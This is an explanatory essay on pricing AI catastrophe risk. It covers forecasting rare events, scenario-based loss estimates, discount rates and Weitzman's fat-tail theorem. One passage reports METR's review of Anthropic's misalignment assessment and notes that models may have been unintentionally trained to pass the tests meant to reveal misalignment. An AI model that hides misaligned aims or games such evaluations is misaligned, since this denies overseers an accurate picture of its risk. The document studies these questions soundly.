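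A forecaster could count similar past events. Car insurers do this, and choosing a different group of drivers for comparison might change their estimates by 20%. Forecasts of political upheavals rely on much looser comparisons. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

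A forecaster could also work from theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament published their reasons, few of which relied on anything quantitative. One scenario had an AI accidentally killing everyone by lowering the Earth's temperature because computers run faster in the cold.

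That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. F and G forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that F would score better than G, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

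These numbers are so large partly because 99% of the events have nothing to do with G's fault, and because F and G never forecast the same events. A contest could remove both problems. If F and G forecast the same 1,000 events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, G would expect ten to happen and about five would. F would get the better logarithmic score roughly nine times in ten. So a tendency to overestimate rare events is detectable, at least when the true probabilities aren't extremely small. But skill at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI, so the lack of comparable events is the stronger part of their argument.

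They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. Logarithmic scoring may also raise the estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that an uncertain forecaster will report the high end of their range. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which is what an expected value requires.

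When a risk is uncertain, its average value can be much higher than its typical value. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, and each has a chance that is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of 100% in one case out of four, 1% in two cases and 0.01% in the last. The average is about 25%, although the risk is 1% or less in three cases out of four. Bates uses this effect in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, to argue that averages mislead. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and the essay stresses that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That may better describe the world we probably live in, but a risk-neutral agency deciding how much to spend should still use the average, because most of the expected loss comes from the unlikely cases where the risk is high.

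### Choosing without a reliable probability

An agency that refuses to estimate Δp still has to decide whether to fund the tests. If it rejects them because they aren't worth $50 million, it is acting as though Δp were below the break-even figure of 1 in 2 million, so it can't claim to have taken no view on the probability. Writing that figure down lets other people dispute it. The agency may have other reasons for rejecting the tests, such as a lack of legal authority, so a rejection doesn't necessarily imply an estimate of Δp.

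Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which means that Δp for such restrictions is negative. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate these risks, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase them. They answered, in effect, that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models, but it is a much weaker objection to the safety tests, which cost each taxpayer very little and forbid nothing.

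They recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. If the safety tests also uncovered $60 million worth of ordinary security flaws, they would be worth funding even if Δp were zero. Few measures against a catastrophe will have side benefits large enough to justify them, and choosing only those that do would mean giving the catastrophe no weight.

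It may also be enough to know which side of a threshold the probability falls on. Christiano told the Toronto audience that AI catastrophe is plausible enough to prepare for whether the chance is 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry agrees that the odds should determine how much we spend but not the direction of policy. Like any break-even test, this works only if every plausible probability falls on the same side of the threshold, and Christiano's range starts at 5%, far above the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Whether that difference matters for the safety tests depends on how much of the risk they remove. Tests that remove 0.1% are worth at least $250 million at every forecast in the table, while tests that remove 0.001% cover their cost only at the experts' upper quartile. A government can therefore sometimes avoid arguing about the probability by collecting better evidence on how well a measure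 works.

### Listing disasters before pricing them

Forecasters can only give probabilities to disasters that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to list them. The method starts from an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance, in which it sends insurers a detailed scenario and asks what they would lose. One scenario describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. It also specifies the wind and the districts downwind.

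For AI, one body would write stories about possible disasters, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how often each disaster might occur and how much damage it would do. The first body would combine these estimates with those for past disasters, publish the result and write another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers.

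The calculation multiplies the yearly frequency of each disaster by its average loss and adds up the results. Suppose the underwriters expect a $200 billion disaster once in 1,000 years. It adds $200 million a year to the total. If an analyst who doesn't write such stories has a one-in-four chance of thinking of this disaster anyway, their estimate will be $150 million a year too low on average. Carpenter and colleagues derive this result for any number of disasters.

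The result assumes that the underwriters are right on average, so that errors in their estimates of losses cancel out. If they consistently exaggerate, reading more stories makes the total worse. The paper acknowledges that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". To guard against frightening stories inflating the estimates, it proposes keeping the underwriters independent, so that they can judge an alarming story to be almost impossible. The method is still a proposal, so nobody has tested whether underwriters would be that sceptical about AI.

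The terrorism exercise is also an incomplete precedent because it mainly requires insurers to estimate losses, which they can do from property values and medical costs. For AI, frequency is harder to estimate, and the insurers' experience with the Atlanta bomb is little help with that. A scenario this detailed has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so underwriters would have to price a whole class of similar attacks. If two classes overlap, they would count some losses twice.

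An agency could check parts of such an estimate by seeing whether separate groups of underwriters agree, comparing their loss figures with those from real attacks, and testing individual steps in a scenario. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and help from a language model made little difference. The AI systems tested are now obsolete, but the study could be repeated with new ones. These checks would not show how often somebody will attempt an attack, or reveal disasters that nobody has imagined.

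The paper's treatment of mitigation may be its most useful part for cost-benefit analysis. The paper identifies a point in each story where someone could have prevented the disaster, and compares the expected loss with and without that action. In the subway story, a monitoring system might detect the terrorist's requests to the AI and alert the security services. If the attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and monitoring would stop half of such attempts, then Δp is 1 in 2,000 a year. Both inputs are still guesses, but the claim about how many attempts monitoring would stop is specific enough to test.

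### What evidence about one developer looks like

AI companies have started to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its main conclusions about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, in words. It describes severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An analyst can't multiply these phrases by the cost of a catastrophe to get an expected loss. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 0.1%, their expected losses differ by a factor of a hundred.

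In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

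The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access to non-public data for a later review, which dealt with the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger.

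The October review is better evidence about the size of the risk (p) than about how much safeguards reduce it (Δp). If the risk was low because the models were limited, the estimate will no longer apply when a more capable model arrives. The review also doesn't show how much the safeguards would reduce the risk from such a model, which an agency would need to know before paying for more of them.

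Tests can also miss misalignment. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes that examining a model's internal workings can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". Cotra, who works on outside investigations at METR, adds that developers may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the tests meant to reveal misalignment. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other developers could then test whether a safeguard works on their own systems.

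## Discounting future harm

An agency pays for the safety tests this year, but the disaster they might prevent could be ten or a hundred years away. To compare the two, analysts use a *discount rate* (r), the yearly rate at which they scale future costs and benefits down to present value. At 7%, a benefit of $107 next year is worth $100 today. All rates below are real, meaning they exclude inflation.

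### The standard formula

The usual formula goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, who published the idea in 1928. Suppose average consumption grows at a rate g. An extra dollar does less for people as they get richer, and relative risk aversion (η) measures how quickly its value falls. A dollar next year therefore adds only 1 ÷ (1 + g)^η as much welfare as a dollar now. Society may also count next year's welfare for slightly less just because it comes later. If so, the analyst divides again by 1 + δ, where δ is the rate of *pure time preference*. Setting the result equal to 1 ÷ (1 + r) gives, for small rates:

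r = δ + η × g

With δ at 0.5%, η at 1.4 and growth of 2%, the discount rate r is 3.3%. The same η also sets distributional weights. It makes a richer person's dollar count for less, whether that person is alive now or will be born in 2080.

The UK adds a term for catastrophic risk to this formula. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the current values as 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, 1 for η and 2% for growth, which makes a discount rate of 3.5%.

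### Money and welfare

A cost-benefit analysis can discount future money and still give future people's welfare full weight. Only δ discounts welfare itself, so if δ is zero, a broken leg in 2126 matters as much as one today. But $100 in 2126 still counts for less than $100 today because the people who get it will probably be richer.

Analysts who convert deaths into money can undervalue future deaths if they hold the value of a statistical life constant. Richer people pay more for safety, so that value should rise as incomes grow. With a constant value and a 3.5% discount rate, a death in 100 years counts as about one thirty-first of a death now. If the value rises by 2% a year along with income, the same death counts as almost a quarter of a death now. The British government avoids part of this problem by using a separate, lower discount rate for health.

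LawAI, a legal research institute, proposed a more drastic correction in its comment on the 2023 draft of the US guidance. It recommended a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. It argued that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar later because people can invest it, but nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists. That is a good reason to expect the price of the lost resource to rise, and the analyst can enter the higher price directly. A zero rate goes too far because any loss that continued forever, however small, would have an infinite present value.

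### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerned climate change. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate, favoured smaller cuts at first and larger ones later. Much of the disagreement came from the discount rate:

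- Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, so r was 1.4%.
- Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at about 2%, so r was 5.5%.

A dollar of harm a century from now has a present value about 50 times as high at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference explains only 1.4 percentage points of the 4.1-point gap between the two rates, though commentators often present the dispute as being about whether future people matter. The rest comes from differences in assumed growth and in η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

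Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less, and discounted it by 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match what investments earn. At 5.5% a year, a dollar grows to about $211 in a century, so a climate project that gives people in 2126 only $50 for each dollar spent now leaves them worse off than an ordinary investment would. This is a strong point if somebody will keep the money invested for them, but if people alive today would spend it instead, the project is being compared with an investment nobody will make. Market returns also reflect how people save for themselves and their children, and may not show what they think they owe to strangers in the next century.

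Stern's values also have odd consequences. Nordhaus imagined a problem that would permanently reduce consumption by 0.1% from 2200, and calculated that Stern's values would justify giving up 56% of a year's world consumption today to prevent it. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, pointed out that in a simple model economy where capital earned 4%, the same values would imply saving 97.5% of income. Dasgupta blamed the low η rather than the low δ. With a higher η, people today would not have to make such large sacrifices for richer descendants, without counting anyone's welfare for less because of when they lived.

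Economists can collect evidence on growth and, less directly, on η, but δ is largely an ethical choice. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites a plausible range of 0% to 1% for δ. British analysts already test very long-term projects with δ set to zero, and CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, has recommended making zero the standard value.

### Official rates in the United States

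US officials have mostly taken their discount rates from financial markets instead of the formula. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts that OMB first set a default of 10% and lowered it to 7% in 1992. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 had agencies show results at both 3%, roughly what savers earn on government bonds, and 7%, roughly what private investment earns before tax.

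In 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a default of 2%. OMB (2023) averaged real yields on ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022, which gave 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023) describes this as nearly the same method that had produced the 3% rate, with newer data.

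Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thought 2% might be too low because central banks had deliberately held interest rates down for part of that period. Cordes suggested 3%, with alternatives of 2% and 4% or 5%. Other reviewers also disliked having a single rate. Joseph Aldy found the reduction reasonable but wanted several rates to convey the uncertainty, and Cary Coglianese warned of a "false sense of precision" (both quoted in Blomquist 2024, *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*).

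OMB's *Appendix D* (2023) set the discount rate for public investment at 2% if an agency had already adjusted the benefits for risk and 3.1% if it hadn't. The extra 1.1 points reflect the fact that public projects tend to yield the most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. A measure against a catastrophe is more like insurance, since its benefits come from preventing the worst outcomes, so there is a case for discounting them at less than 2%.

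In 2025, the White House order against the 2023 circular restored the old rates of 3% and 7% for regulation, and the memo from Vought restored 7% as the default for public investment. ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, a notice from the national association of floodplain managers, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) raised its rate from 3.1% to 7% for every disaster-protection project it had not yet funded. A flood wall that prevents $1 million of damage a year for 50 years is worth about $25 million at 3.1% and $14 million at 7%, so a $20 million wall that would have passed the cost-benefit test now fails it.

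Environmental Protection Agency staff must manually enter the restored rates into a tool for valuing cleaner air, because its default rate is still 2%. In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental websites, objects that the government made the change without the peer review that a federal law requires.

| Discount rate | Who has used it | $1 after 10 years | $1 after 100 years |
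|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $0.87 | $0.25 |
| 2% | US, 2023 to 2025 | $0.82 | $0.14 |
| 3% | US regulation, lower rate | $0.74 | $0.05 |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | $0.59 | $0.005 |
| 7% | US regulation, higher rate, and public investment | $0.51 | $0.001 |

The US government expects to borrow at real interest rates well below 7%. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) puts the real rate at 1.6% on ten-year Treasury debt and 2% on 30-year debt, but agencies may use these rates only for decisions like whether to lease or buy a building. The argument for 7% is that public spending and regulation displace private investment, which would have earned about 7%.

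Displaced investment is a real cost, but a 7% discount rate is a crude way to count it. Economists generally prefer to convert the lost investment into lost consumption, then discount everything at the lower rate. Suppose each dollar of cost displaces a dollar of capital that would have paid its owners 7 cents a year forever, and they would have spent it all. At 2%, that income is worth $3.50, so the analyst should multiply the cost by 3.5. Discounting at 7% instead of 2% has a much larger effect on distant benefits, reducing the present value of a benefit 100 years away by a factor of 120. The difference between the two adjustments would be smaller if the owners reinvested some of their income. Cordes agrees the conversion is correct in principle but thinks agencies would need detailed worked examples to apply it consistently.

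### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Suppose an analyst thinks the right discount rate for the next century is equally likely to be 2% or 7%. The analyst needs to average the present values at these rates, not the rates themselves. A dollar in 100 years is worth 13.8 cents today at 2% and 0.1 cents at 7%, for an average of 7 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4.5% would give only 1.2 cents. Averaging present values gives a single rate of 4.2% for a dollar in ten years and 2.2% for a dollar in 300 years. Over long periods the high rate adds almost nothing to the average, so the single rate approaches the lowest rate the analyst considers possible.

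Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, published this argument in 1998. Christian Gollier, a French economist, found that the same reasoning seemed to prove the opposite when worked forwards from the present. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $7 at 2% and $868 at 7%. The average is about $437, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, and this rate rises as the time horizon lengthens. Weitzman and Gollier resolved the puzzle together in 2010. People are much richer in a world where investments earn 7% for a century, so an extra dollar is worth less to them, and it is a mistake to average the two sums as if a dollar were equally useful in both worlds. With this corrected, both calculations give a rate that falls as the horizon lengthens. The effect depends on lasting uncertainty about rates. If rates only fluctuate around a known average, the good and bad years largely cancel out.

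OMB applied this idea in 2023 by simulating 100,000 paths for interest rates, each with a slowly drifting trend. The resulting schedule stayed at 2% until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1% by 2164. The decline started so late that it made little difference for a century. A dollar in 2123 was worth about 15 cents, compared with 14 at a constant 2%, and a dollar in 2172 was worth about 8 cents instead of 5. Cordes warned that the shape of such a schedule is sensitive to its assumptions. British rates also decline, starting after 30 years. The 2025 reversal removed the US schedule. Weitzman himself later argued that extreme outcomes could matter more than the choice of rate.

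### The chance of extinction inside the rate

Stern's 0.1% and the UK's extra 1% both account for the chance that the future never happens. If humanity has a probability L of ending each year, a benefit in year t arrives only with probability (1 − L)^t. Multiplying the benefit by that probability has the same effect as adding about L to the discount rate. Stern's figure implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity will end within a century.

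The British figure, read the same way, would imply a 63% chance, but it covers much more than extinction. LawAI quotes an older definition, an event so devastating that "all returns from policies, programmes or projects are eliminated". The current guidance gives natural disasters unconnected to the project as an example, and includes a small premium because projects' returns tend to be highest in good times. A larger L raises the discount rate and lowers the value of protecting later generations, so the British term works against the proper caution about catastrophe that LawAI praised it for showing.

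Including the risk of catastrophe in the discount rate is reasonable for most policies. A new railway is useless if an asteroid has killed its passengers, and building the railway does not affect the chance of a strike. The method goes wrong when the policy changes the risk already included in the rate.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year, and a measure would remove that risk completely. Ignoring other dangers, humanity has a 60.5% chance of surviving for 50 years without the measure and a 100% chance with it. The measure therefore adds 39.5 percentage points to the probability that people will be alive to benefit in year 50. If an analyst then discounts that gain at a rate that still includes the 1%, it shrinks to 23.9 points. This counts the danger twice, first as the harm the measure prevents and again as a reason to doubt that anyone will be alive to benefit,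 even though the measure has removed that doubt.

To avoid this, the analyst should take the AI risk out of the discount rate and state the chance of survival separately with and without the measure. Risks that the measure doesn't affect, including any AI risk that would remain either way, can stay in the rate. These remaining risks limit the value of preventing extinction in the near term. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every year from other causes, surviving this decade would add only about 100 years on average.

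### When the rate decides the comparison

The choice between a 2% and a 7% discount rate has a modest effect on how much a catastrophe expected in about a decade counts today. A dollar of damage in ten years is worth 82 cents now at the lower rate and 51 cents at the higher one, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio reaches two only when the disaster is more than 14 years away. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which returns 1.6 times its cost at 7%, would return 2.6 times its cost at 2%.

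Before discounting, safety tests that lower the probability of a $100 trillion disaster by 1 in 500,000 prevent an expected $200 million of losses. The fraud unit prevents $89 million of losses by the FBI's count and $630 million by the Consumer Federation of America's.

| When the disaster would happen | Value of the tests at 2% | Value of the tests at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $164 million | $102 million |
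| In 30 years | $110 million | $26 million |
| In 100 years | $28 million | $0.2 million |

If the disaster is ten years away, the tests win at both discount rates using the FBI's count, and the fraud unit wins at both using the Consumer Federation's. At 30 years, the choice of rate changes which option wins if the agency uses the FBI's count. At 100 years, the tests aren't worth their $50 million cost at either rate. Forecasters who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have less reason than climate economists to argue about discounting.

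That changes once the analyst counts later generations, because the loss then continues long after the disaster. Suppose everyone dies in ten years, and each later year of human life would have been worth the same amount. The present value of the loss is about 7 years' worth at a 7% discount rate, 41 years' worth at 2% and 990 years' worth at 0.1%. Choosing 2% instead of 7% raised the value of the tests by a factor of only 1.6, but it raises this loss by a factor of almost 6, and choosing 0.1% raises it by a factor of more than 100. The 0.1% rate is the most relevant of the three for anyone who gives future welfare nearly full weight, because the growth term in the formula justifies discounting money but not lives.

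### If AI makes the economy grow much faster

All the official rates assume growth of a few per cent a year at most. In Growiec and Prettner's model of AI that can do all human work, growth is 30% a year. With η at 1.5 and δ at 0.5%, the formula then gives a discount rate of 45.5%, so a dollar in ten years is worth about 2 cents today. A scheme that saved money now to refund fraud victims in the 2030s would look nearly worthless, because the victims would by then be so rich that the refund would matter little to them.

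Applying that rate to deaths valued at today's prices would be a mistake. The price of a year of life is the welfare it contains divided by the welfare from an extra dollar. As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less welfare, so the price of a year of life rises at least as fast as η × g, as long as living well remains better than merely subsisting. This rise cancels the growth term in the discount rate, leaving only pure time preference and any risks that belong in the rate. Very fast growth therefore weakens the case for preventing future losses of money, but not the case for preventing extinction.

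In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates would rise if people expected either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe, because in both cases they would have less reason to save. The US government's 2026 forecast of a 2% interest rate on 30-year debt is too low to be consistent with decades of 30% growth. But the forecast rests on the administration's own budget assumptions, so it reflects what officials are planning for and is weak evidence about AI.

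Average growth can also hide some people's losses. If automation makes shareholders rich while a group of displaced workers gets poorer by 1% a year, g is −1% for those workers. With η at 1.4 and δ at 0.5%, their discount rate is −0.9%, so a dollar they lose ten years from now counts as about $1.09 today.

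## Fat tails and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that extreme outcomes could matter more than the discount rate because there is too little evidence to show how unlikely they are. The paper's main result, the dismal theorem, gives conditions under which an extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value. None of the conditions is specific to climate, and Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might deserve the same treatment.

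### How limited data produce a fat tail

A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of increasingly extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. Weitzman shows that people who assume a bell curve can end up with a fat-tailed distribution just because they don't know how wide the curve is.

The theorem has four premises:

- Future consumption is uncertain. Its growth, measured as a logarithm, follows a distribution whose mean people know but whose spread they don't.
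- People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
- Before looking at the data, they treat very large spreads as unlikely but possible, with a probability that falls only as a power of the spread.
- Relative risk aversion (η) stays above zero however poor people become. Economists usually assume that it is constant.

The first three premises create the fat tail. If an analyst knew the spread of a bell curve, a result six standard deviations below the mean would have a chance of about 1 in a billion. An analyst with only ten observations has to allow for the true spread being larger than those ten suggest, so the chance of a result six estimated standard deviations below the mean rises to roughly 1 in 10,000. The resulting distribution, Student's t, looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tail stays fat however many observations the analyst collects.

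The fourth premise determines how much the extremes matter. If η is constant and today's consumption is 1, an extra dollar at consumption c gets a weight of c^−η, as with distributional weights. If η is 2, the dollar gets a weight of 100 when consumption is a tenth of today's. Weitzman asks how much present consumption people should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is the average of c^−η over all possible levels of future consumption, multiplied by a factor for pure time preference.

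That average is infinite because, as consumption falls, the value of the extra unit eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Let z be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, so that c = e^−z. The value grows as e^(ηz). Far out in the tail, the probability shrinks as 1 ÷ z^m, where m rises with the number of observations. If η is 2 and m is 10, value times probability shrinks until z = 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, and then grows without limit. If m is 100, it starts growing at z = 50. More data therefore move the turning point further out but never remove it. Time preference doesn't change the result, because it only multiplies an infinite average by a constant.

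### A toy case

The same thing happens in a case simple enough to work by hand. With η at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare at consumption c is −1 ÷ c. If consumption falls to 10^−k of today's level, the loss is 10^k − 1, measured in years of present consumption at today's value of a dollar. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth, and each further tenfold fall is a quarter as likely as the one before, so the probability is proportional to 4^−k. In the last column, each further fall is instead one-twentieth as likely.

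| Step k | Consumption left | Loss | Probability (4^−k) | Expected loss (4^−k) | Expected loss (20^−k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% | 0.62 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.016% | 1.56 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99,999 | 0.004% | 3.91 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 999,999 | 0.001% | 9.77 | 0.003 |

If probability falls as 4^−k, each step is ten times as bad and a quarter as likely as the one before, so it adds about 2.5 times as much expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If probability falls as 20^−k, each step adds about half as much expected loss as the one before, and the total never exceeds 0.19.

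An analyst can make the first sum finite by treating some step as the worst case, but about 60% of the total then comes from that step, the least likely one. Stopping at step 3 gives a total of 0.96, and people would give up 49% of their consumption to remove the whole risk. Stopping at step 6 gives a total of 16.2, and they would give up 94%. As the analyst adds more steps, the share of consumption they would give up approaches 100%, whereas it never passes 16% if the probabilities fall as 20^−k.

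The toy case measures the total expected loss, while Weitzman measures the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption, which can be infinite even when the expected loss is finite. At step k an extra unit is worth 100^k times as much as today, so its value weighted by probability grows 25-fold per step if the probabilities fall as 4^−k, and fivefold if they fall as 20^−k. Weitzman's tail is also much fatter than either version of the toy case. If m is 10, a 51st tenfold fall is only about 18% less likely than a 50th.

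### Weitzman's cap on the loss

Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die, and treats death as a fixed loss. This keeps the amount worth spending on preventing climate change finite, so Weitzman doesn't conclude that people should spend everything they have on it. The floor depends on λ, which Weitzman calls a "VSL-like parameter". λ resembles the ordinary value of a statistical life but represents what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person.

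With η at 2, death lowers utility by λ units, and people would give up a share qλ ÷ (1 + qλ) of their consumption to avoid a catastrophe with probability q. Weitzman uses a rough λ of 100 for an ordinary statistical life, at which people would give up 33% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. He thinks λ should be much higher for a whole civilisation. For the same 0.5% chance, the share is 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000.

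Nobody knows how to measure λ. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) made a rough calculation for a 5% chance of 10°C of warming, treating such warming as the death of humanity. At an ordinary value of a statistical life, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. Weitzman called the example "extraordinarily nonrobust" and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to find an upper limit.

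### The value of a dollar near zero consumption

Some critics reject the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that might drive consumption to zero and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If η is constant and above 1, we should pay it however small the probability, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

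Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, calculates the effect of such a limit. The model assumes that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of what it would otherwise be, which is much harsher than the usual assumption. It compares two distributions for T, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. With η at 2 and no limit, an extra unit of consumption is worth 13 times what it is worth today under the thin tail and an infinite amount under the fat tail.

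The table shows the results if the value of an extra unit stops rising once consumption has fallen far enough.

| Fall in consumption at which the value stops rising | Expected value with the thin tail | Expected value with the fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86% (6°C) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 91% (10°C) | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 95% (20°C) | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the lowest limit, the thin-tailed distribution justifies spending more than the fat-tailed one, because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming. Pindyck is right that a fat tail alone doesn't settle how much to spend.

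Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that any such limit removes the infinity, but replies that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. The table also supports this, since moving the limit from 86% to 95% changes the thin-tailed result by about a sixth but more than doubles the fat-tailed one. Weitzman later called infinity a "side show" because he thought the real problem was that defensible assumptions gave very different answers.

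Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, suggests replacing constant relative risk aversion with a smoother function that stays finite at zero consumption. The results hardly change with the function's parameter, ν, once it is above about 1, but between 0.001 and 1 the value of an extra unit of future consumption varies by a factor of about 100 million. In Millner's example, setting ν to 1 oddly implies that a dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone living on today's average. Anyone who finds that too low has to choose a smaller ν, in the range where the results depend heavily on its exact value.

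Millner also shows that a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority can make society's total loss infinite, even when each person's loss is limited.

### Evidence on the tail

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough for the theorem to apply. He looked at data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, in which output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1%. If the overall trend continued, each further tenfold fall would be about 17,000 times less likely than the one before. The trend among falls of more than 70% implies a fatter tail, with each further tenfold fall about 230 times less likely. With η at 2, both ratios are high enough for the toy sum, which converges above 10, and for Weitzman's measure, which converges above 100. Nordhaus concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is higher than economists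 normally observe.

These figures are reassuring only about the kinds of disaster countries have already been through, mostly wars and collapsing commodity prices. A country in ruins can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, but after a worldwide collapse nobody would be able to help. Weitzman's argument concerns events outside past experience, so a trend in past events can't refute it.

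Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman puts the chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries at 5%, partly by averaging the upper estimates of 22 studies. Nordhaus objects that combining independent studies should narrow the range, and that averaging their upper limits discards this information. Weitzman answers that the studies are rival models, not repeated measurements, and that even a 2% chance would be alarming. Nordhaus also uses Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner replies that damage could be unlimited even if temperature is not. In the usual models, people still consume something when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can instead reach zero at some possible temperature, the infinity in Weitzman's theorem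 returns.

Millner agrees with the critics that Weitzman's statistical argument is fragile. The third premise, about very large spreads, is one way to represent ignorance before seeing any data. Another standard method, maximum entropy, gives the unknown spread an exponential distribution, which makes the tail of the final distribution thin. Two analysts who both claim ignorance can therefore disagree about whether the theorem applies.

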